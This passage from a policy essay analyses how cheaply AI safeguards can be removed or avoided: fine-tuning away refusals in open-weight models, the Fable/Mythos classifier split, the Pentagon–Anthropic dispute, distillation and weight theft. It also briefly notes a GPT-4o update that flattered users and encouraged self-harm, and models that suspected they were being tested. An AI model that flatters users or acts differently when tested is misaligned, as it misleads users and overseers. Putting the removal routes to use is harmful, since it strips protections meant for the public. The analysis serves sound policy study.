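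The tests were much more demanding than usual, but OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues admit that a better attacker might have got more out of the model, for example by collecting more data or restoring the text the filter had removed. However, they did not fine-tune the other companies' models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

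They also point out a problem with judging a new model only by how much danger it adds to what people can already download. Each company could correctly say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than the last one, but after enough releases the best open-weight model would be very dangerous. Preventing this also requires an absolute limit on how dangerous a released model can be.

A test before release also measures only what attackers can do with the methods available at the time. People can still download gpt-oss and combine it with later data and tools, and OpenAI cannot undo the release if the result is worse than it expected.

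### Does restricting open weights miss the target?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that it does. The argument has four main parts:

1. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards of closed models whenever their makers sell it as a service, as the ten-example result showed.
2. Restricting the release of weights therefore leaves the underlying weakness in place.
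3. People who lose access to open models will look for other sources, such as informal copies and foreign providers, which are harder to supervise.
4. Poorer countries will lose the most. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs, so for many others an open-weight model is the main alternative to depending on a foreign company.

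The fourth point is a serious drawback of restriction, however dangerous the models are. The first is true but leaves out an important difference between closed and published models. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the data customers send, refuse a job, close an account and repair the model for everyone. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and see who is using it for what, while nobody can recall a published model.

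In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Gomes's evidence for the third point mostly concerns computer chips. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI processors in about seven months. If people will smuggle hardware on that scale, they will also copy files, so a ban in one country probably wouldn't remove a model already in circulation. The ban could still prevent the release of a new model if its maker obeyed the law.

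Gomes would rather put the controls in the hardware, with chips that record large training runs or limit unapproved ones, and an international body to oversee them. Smuggling is a problem for this plan too, and so is the small amount of computing that removal requires. European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Maiwald and colleagues needed at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ to undo the filter in their largest model, about 400,000 times fewer. Detecting work on that scale would mean monitoring almost everyone who uses the chips, and older chips would not have the monitoring built in.

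A company can also delay publishing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, so that the company can watch how people use it and improve its safeguards while it still controls every copy. After the weights are published, the company can only make later models safer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report on tests by British and American government institutes. Eleven days is long enough for some useful tests, but not to learn much about how millions of people will use a model.

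| | OpenAI's test of gpt-oss | Filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* | Largest filtered protein model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the original | No reliable figure | About $90,000 for computing, estimated from the cost of fine-tuning | Less than $20,000 for computing, estimated in the same way |
| Cost of defeating the safeguard | No figure for removing refusals, but an assumed budget in the millions of dollars for the whole attack | About $50, if the attacker has the text | At most $79, with public data |
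| Time | No reliable figure | About 10 hours on one processor | 12 to 20 hours on one processor |
| People | Five researchers | Ten researchers, who also made the model | Twelve researchers, who also made the model |
| What they already knew | Everything about their own model | What the filter had removed | What the filter had removed |
| Why they did it | To measure the danger before release | To test the safeguard | To test the safeguard |
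| Result and losses | Almost no refusals, with general abilities kept | Resistance for up to 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the original training | Nearly all the missing performance restored, with a very small loss elsewhere likely |

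## When the maker lifts the safeguards

A company that keeps its model's weights private can stop outsiders from training the safeguards away, as people do with open-weight models, but it can still lift the safeguards itself. A customer may have a good use for a less restricted version, or a government may demand one. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", the manufacturer shortened the First Law because a military research station asked it to. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, lifted some safeguards for approved customers and refused to lift others for the US Defense Department.

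### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

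The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the Defense Department dispute, lists three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude:

1. Training makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably.
2. Separate software watches for harmful activity as it happens, and sometimes intervenes.
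3. A usage policy, which customers agree to, forbids certain uses.

Fable and Mythos differ in the second layer. Fable's classifiers, programs that check for risky requests, block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research tasks. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both versions have the same weights, so any refusals Anthropic trained into the model are in Mythos too.

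These filters are about as far from an entangled safeguard as possible. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Customers pay the same for both versions, $8 per million tokens they send and $40 per million they receive. Anthropic has not published what the model cost to develop, but it did not have to train a second one to offer Mythos, so the relative cost of the less constrained version is close to zero for the maker.

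Keeping the filters separate from the model also has advantages. Anthropic can correct a filter that blocks too much without changing the model. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and the company says it is just as well protected. Customers can't switch the filters off, because they reach the model through Anthropic's servers, but somebody who stole the weights would get the model without the filters.

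### Who gets Mythos

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for security professionals who want fewer restrictions, describes three levels of access:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Finding weaknesses and responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, and tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
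| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None, because the US government helps with each review |

The launch announcement mentions only organisations, but the guide includes Mythos at every level, so independent researchers can also apply. They need a passport or similar document, a description of the work, and perhaps a live photograph. Organisations that want to carry out attacks need much more, including background checks on staff and evidence of experience, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Biomedical researchers apply through a separate programme.

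Approved customers still face some limits. All three levels forbid extortion, election interference and damage to the physical world, among other things, and customers may still have requests refused or blocked. By default, Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days, and it can withdraw access at any time.

Some of these checks rely on organisations to describe their own security controls honestly. A criminal could lie about them or take over an approved customer's account, though the limits on users and the rules about passwords and devices make this harder. With these measures, the protection around Mythos consists largely of paperwork and monitoring, which somebody has to keep doing well.

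The case for taking this risk is that defenders need the same skills as attackers. To fix a security hole in a web browser before a criminal uses it, someone has to find it and often prove that it is dangerous. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results. Grinstead is not a neutral source, because Mozilla has worked closely with Anthropic all year, but Firefox's users benefit from the repairs either way.

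Restricting access too tightly wastes some of that benefit. In June 2026 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that even 200 would barely make a difference to the industry, and he wanted everyone to be able to check their own code. But any new user might misuse the model, and the public version can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who asks for the same thing.

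In biology too, a rule that stops strangers from asking about a dangerous disease can stop the people whose job is to fight it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its other suppliers to fix this.

### The Pentagon's demand

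The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used models called Claude Gov since March 2025. These already had fewer limits than the public version. Their monitoring software gave each request a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

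In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's reasons were partly practical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that giving up these limits would contradict its founding purpose.

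The department mainly argued that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do within the law. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, recalled Anthropic suggesting that the department could phone for permission if it ever needed an exception. Anthropic offered this in addition to the limits, and the California court found no evidence that it had wanted any other role in operational decisions, though it's easy to see why a commander would object to having to phone for permission.

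On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the department formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

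In the earlier examples, a penalty discouraged people from removing a safeguard, but here the government penalized Anthropic for keeping one. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone, at least ten times as much as losing the agreement. Anthropic could survive this, and its reported value later rose above $900 billion, but a smaller company might have had to give in.

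### What the other companies accepted

In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. A company that wanted new work therefore had to accept those terms or persuade the department to make an exception. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Amodei was criticising a rival that had just replaced his company, so his description is not good evidence of what the layer does.

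For the department, then, getting a model without Anthropic's two limits mostly meant changing supplier. Michael said in June 2026 that the move was roughly two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reports. That much had taken about four months, compared with the fifty years in Gerrigel's estimate. But the department lost a product that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities", and nobody has published what the change cost.

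### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because the department had used two laws. It won the California case and has so far lost the one in Washington.

In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had done or planned either, and concluded that the government was illegally punishing the company for publicly criticising it. The day after the formal declaration, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government had also been discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

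The law in the Washington case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the department. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating its design, even if the company means well. In the words quoted by ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also thought the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

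Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked, even if the restriction was lawful. National Law Review adds that the ruling might apply to a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, since it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar the rest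 of the federal government from using Anthropic's products.

### A clause in a contract and a habit in the weights

The two limits at the centre of the dispute were in Anthropic's usage policy, not in Claude Gov's software. The California court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The company could not alter the model or shut it down. It also could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if officials had ignored the policy.

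A contractual limit like this works only on a customer that keeps its agreements or fears a lawsuit. The department presumably wanted the limit removed because its own lawyers and contractors would otherwise have had to follow it. Removing it would have required a new agreement but no engineering.

A trained limit is different because it is part of the model's weights and applies wherever the model runs. If Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse to choose targets, the refusal would have worked even on a secret network that the company could not see, though a determined user might have found a way to bypass it. To lift the limit, Anthropic would have had to train a new version, and the department would have had to test and approve it before use. The training itself might not have cost much, judging by how cheaply people have removed refusals from open-weight models.

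A trained limit also worries the customer more, because it is hard to see. The department first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the government argued instead that a future model might contain hidden restrictions. Nobody produced evidence that Anthropic intended this, but an army has reason to care whether its software will refuse an order it has not tried yet. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that fear as reasonable.

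If the ruling stands, AI companies face a choice between limits in a contract, which are easy to ignore, and limits in the model's weights, which could get a company excluded from defence work.

### What holds a maker to its own rules

Nothing in either case suggests that the law required Anthropic to keep the safeguards it kept. The Defense Production Act might even have forced the company to lift them, although the government never tested this. Within a few months, the same government wanted looser limits on its armed forces' use of Claude and tighter limits on the public's use. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic restored two earlier models in July 2026 with a stronger filter, after American export controls had interrupted access.

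A law against a particular use of AI would protect people better than a law about the model. If Congress banned a kind of surveillance, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it, whichever company supplied the software. Enforcing the ban would still require someone to discover violations on secret networks.

A contract's restrictions bind the customer only until the maker agrees to drop them. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and could also have given up the last two. The Americans whom the surveillance clause protected were not parties to the agreement, so they probably could not have enforced it.

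Outside inspectors can at least find out whether a safeguard still works. Three organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. But the filters can differ from one customer to the next, so testing the public version doesn't reveal what a particular customer can do. Both versions were also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. And inspectors can't keep a safeguard in place unless somebody with power over the company acts on what they find.

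The company's own staff could refuse to remove the safeguards. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies supported Anthropic in the California case, warning that the government's measures would discourage experts from debating how AI could be catastrophically misused. In the Washington case, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity, according to the court record in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Supporting a competitor's lawsuit takes some courage, but it is different from refusing to remove safeguards at one's own company.

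Staff refusal is most effective when the work needs many people. One executive can waive a contractual limit, and a few engineers can probably switch off a filter. If a safeguard were so entangled with the model's abilities that lifting it took hundreds of researchers and another year of training, many more people would have the chance to object, resign or tell a journalist. Entanglement would therefore help protect a safeguard from its maker as well as from outsiders.

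Even then, the refusal would protect only one company's model. The Pentagon did not need Anthropic to change its mind once other companies were willing to supply it.

| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | The Defense Department's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the original | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Cost of lifting the safeguards | No second model to train, and the same price for customers | A new agreement, which Anthropic refused, or a change of supplier at an unknown cost |
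| Time | None for the maker, then two days or more to approve a customer | About five months of negotiation, then about four months for two-thirds of the move to other suppliers |
| People | Anthropic's own staff | Negotiators on both sides, then staff across the department |
| What they already knew | Everything about their own model | How Claude performed in government work |
| Why they did it | To help defenders and biomedical researchers | To use AI for any lawful purpose without a supplier's veto |
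| Result and losses | Fewer limits for approved customers, with no loss of abilities | Anthropic kept two limits and lost defence work, and the department gave up Claude |

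## Copying the leading AI models

The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies had capable models. Anyone else who dislikes a company's safeguards could build a new model without them, if they could match the original's abilities in a reasonable time and at an affordable price. The proverb "What man has done, man can aspire to do" implies that they could. AI is a good test of this because rivals are always trying to match the leading models, and some publish how they did it.

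A rival can work out the method for itself, train its own model on the leading model's answers, or steal the weights.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 would place among the top 500 American students in a qualifier for the country's mathematical olympiad. The announcement only outlined the method. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve o1's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training data or the cost. It also hid the chain of thought from customers, as Willison pointed out at the time in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

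The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, in January 2025, just over four months later. It published the weights and a long paper on how it had trained them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe starting from a model that had only learned to predict text, then repeating these steps:

1. Give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a programming exercise.
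2. Let it write 16 attempts.
3. Score each attempt by simple rules, mainly whether the final answer is right.
4. Adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect.

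Nobody showed the model how to reason at this stage. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But this trial model, called R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, trained it on thousands of tidied-up examples of R1-Zero's reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning again. These are some of the results:

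| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (share of human competitors beaten) | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and competitive programming, but it scored lower on factual knowledge. The o1 scores come from OpenAI, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from China. They are for the 17 December version of o1, released about five weeks before R1.

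R1 had high test scores but was not a full substitute for o1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, though they think more recent open-weight models are good enough for it. The claim about R1 is probably too sweeping, but customers need a model to do more than solve competition problems.

By September 2024, some of DeepSeek's researchers had already published the training algorithm that R1 used, and the company had built several earlier models. So an experienced team needed four months to catch up, and a new team would need longer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), published that December, describes using a model from the R1 series to teach another model, so some version of R1 was working even sooner, within about three and a half months of OpenAI's announcement.

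OpenAI's main contribution was to show that the approach worked, so its rivals knew what to spend their money on. Similarly, the bombing of Hiroshima showed other governments that an atomic bomb was possible.

As usual with language models, R1's safety training came late. DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers it had labelled safe or unsafe. Somebody who wanted R1's reasoning without its refusals could have skipped that step. In the earlier formula for rebuilding, u (the cost of replacing the safeguard's role) would be about zero.

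### The $5.9 million figure

DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for V3, which includes the base model that R1 started from. Guo and colleagues put the additional training for R1 at $294,000, bringing the total to about $5.9 million. Both figures assume that DeepSeek rented its processors for $2 an hour each.

DeepSeek's cost figures for V3 and R1 leave out a lot. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The R1 figure counts only time on one type of processor, so it omits preliminary experiments that DeepSeek ran on another type with a smaller model. Neither figure includes salaries. The final V3 run had no serious failures, probably because DeepSeek had already made its mistakes in the experiments it did not count.

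Buying hardware adds even more to the cost for a team that can't rent it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 processors. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost about $61 million, or ten times the reported cost of training.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a fully open American model, shows how the extra work adds to the cost. Training its 32-billion-parameter version would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor hour, but that mostly covers applying a method the researchers had already worked out. To choose a single number in one later stage, they tried four settings, using 256 processors for 36 hours on each. That took 36,864 processor hours, or about $74,000 at the same rate.

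OpenAI hasn't said what o1 cost, so nobody outside the company can calculate how R1's cost compares. Six million dollars is a good estimate of what a team that already knows exactly what to do would pay to repeat DeepSeek's final training runs. A team that had to work out the method would pay more.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. AI companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It works like this:

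1. The developer collects a large number of questions or tasks.
2. A strong model, the teacher, answers them.
3. The developer discards answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. A second model, the student, trains on the rest until it tends to give similar answers.

Copying a model's reasoning costs less than discovering it because the original model has already gone through the trial and error. Training R1-Zero cost $202,000 in computing, and the model generated about 5.3 million attempts along the way, many of them wrong. Guo and colleagues later used a model that could reason well to help produce about 800,000 examples, at a computing cost of $10,000, or little more than a cent each. They then trained six smaller models on these examples, and the resulting models reasoned better than their earlier versions.

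A student model still needs a good base model, since 800,000 examples will not teach it everything it would learn from trillions of words. For R1, the base model made up about 95% of the reported cost. Distillation is also mainly a way to catch up with existing models, because the teacher model has to exist first.

The student's developer decides what the student copies. If the developer asks the teacher only for computer programs, the answers will contain few refusals for the student to learn from. Similarly, the PC clone makers could have left an unwanted rule out of their specification. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models trained on another model's answers without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

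### Accusations against Chinese companies

After R1 came out, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). DeepSeek had not commented publicly.

In DeepSeek's paper, Guo and colleagues say that they trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of that training. But they noticed that some web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Mahmood, a policy researcher who testified to Congress in April 2026, cited the same paper and described R1 as the product of a distillation attack, but DeepSeek admits only this possible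 indirect learning in it. OpenAI had also hidden o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied the ability that made R1 famous.

Anthropic offered more detail later that February. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
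|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and computers |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

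Anthropic's account, if right, shows who asked the questions, but not how much the answers helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few compared with the 800,000 examples it made with its own models. Anthropic concluded that these companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and that restrictions on selling chips to China were therefore working. Anthropic competes with all three companies and has long supported those restrictions, so it has an interest in both conclusions.

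The answers would not have cost much. Generating 3.4 million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $680,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's current output price of $40 per million tokens. Moonshot would also have had to pay the firms that resell access, and then train its own model.

The argument became more political in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. According to *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026), he also defended distillation as a legitimate way to make smaller models, so the government's complaint was about copying in secret. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation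 against Moonshot in September.

In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), several researchers said they had seen no evidence for the government's claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a newsletter article, attributes K3's efficiency to changes in its design, which Claude's answers could not have supplied. But Moonshot could have made those changes and also trained K3 on Claude's answers.

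A maker can try to stop distillation by closing suspicious accounts, but one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and replaced those that Anthropic closed. The maker also can't hide its model's answers from the customers who pay for them.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes a model's weights gets all its abilities without paying to train it. Copying the weights is also quick. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). If each parameter takes half a byte to store, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in about three hours. Someone who got past the owner's security could copy a private model of the same size just as easily.

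In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND sorted that security into five levels, according to the attackers it should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

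A company at level 3 might be safe from every criminal and still lose its model to a single government. This fits the earlier point that a safeguard must withstand the team that can defeat it for the least money.

The best-known leaks happened after companies had shared their models' weights with outsiders. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. In 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. These cases give little evidence about how hard it is to steal a model that never leaves its maker's computers.

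Someone who stole a model's weights could cheaply remove any refusals trained into them, and the separate filters would not come with the weights. Theft may therefore be the cheapest way for a government with the necessary spies to get an unrestricted model, and the cost of theft does not depend on how much the developer spent on research.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used this score to measure how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

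The "not significantly better" test is generous to open-weight models. The researchers recalculated the scores many times with slightly different selections of results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. When they required its actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter test. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, which was higher than GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 but lower than the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025. So it was at least five months behind when it was released.

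Even the stricter figure may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on public ones, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

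The gap also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity. Four to eight months is a reasonable overall range.

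Kimi K3 came out after Epoch AI's main study, so it can be used to check the study's findings. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot said K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. In blind comparisons, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites. But Moonshot also admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best closed models (quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*), and some critics accused the company of training K3 to do well on tests. K3 suggests that the gap can briefly become very small for some tasks while remaining for others.

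Other companies released large open-weight models later in the year. Mistral published the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Amazon's money did not put it ahead of Moonshot, at least in coding. Still, developers on three continents can now produce large open-weight models.

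### Cheaper to run, cheaper to train

News reports often confuse the cost of training a model with the cost of using it. If training costs T and each task costs c, the developer's total for n tasks is

T + n × c

Someone who downloads the weights pays only for the second part. Ergo ran at a tenth of Opus 5.5's cost on Amazon's test. If an attempt with Opus cost $1, each completed task would cost about $1.18 with Opus and 15 cents with Ergo, assuming failures were easy to spot. This comparison doesn't include what Amazon spent training Ergo.

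In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of running an AI that reaches a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a difficult science test fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. This 750-fold fall is an extreme example, since the average rate would have produced a fall of at most about 47-fold over the same period.

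Hardware requirements have fallen too. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year. That delay matters more than the price of a data centre to somebody who wants to run an unrestricted model at home.

Lower running costs help with training methods like R1's, though they do not automatically make training cheaper. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating the model's attempts, so a model that is cheaper to run can be trained on more attempts for the same money.

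Training also gets more efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.8 million processor hours used to train V3 with the 30.8 million that Meta used, on superior processors, to train a Llama model that was no better. Epoch AI's estimates give a similar result for more recent models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the index after training with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150.0 after about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative.

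By that measure, K2.5 almost matched GPT-5 with about 9% as much computing. That looks unusually low beside the 65% that Mansfield's imitators typically spent, but Mansfield's figure covered every cost of launching a product, and Epoch AI's estimates cover only training. OpenAI might also have been able to train GPT-5 again in January for much less than it first spent.

### Chips, capital and a few months' delay

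Arguably, though, very few organisations can copy the leading models. A private group with $1 million couldn't pay for DeepSeek's final training runs, let alone the research before them. R1 had 18 core contributors and more than a hundred others, many of whom had worked on DeepSeek's earlier models. The newest models are also much larger; K3 has four times as many parameters as V3.

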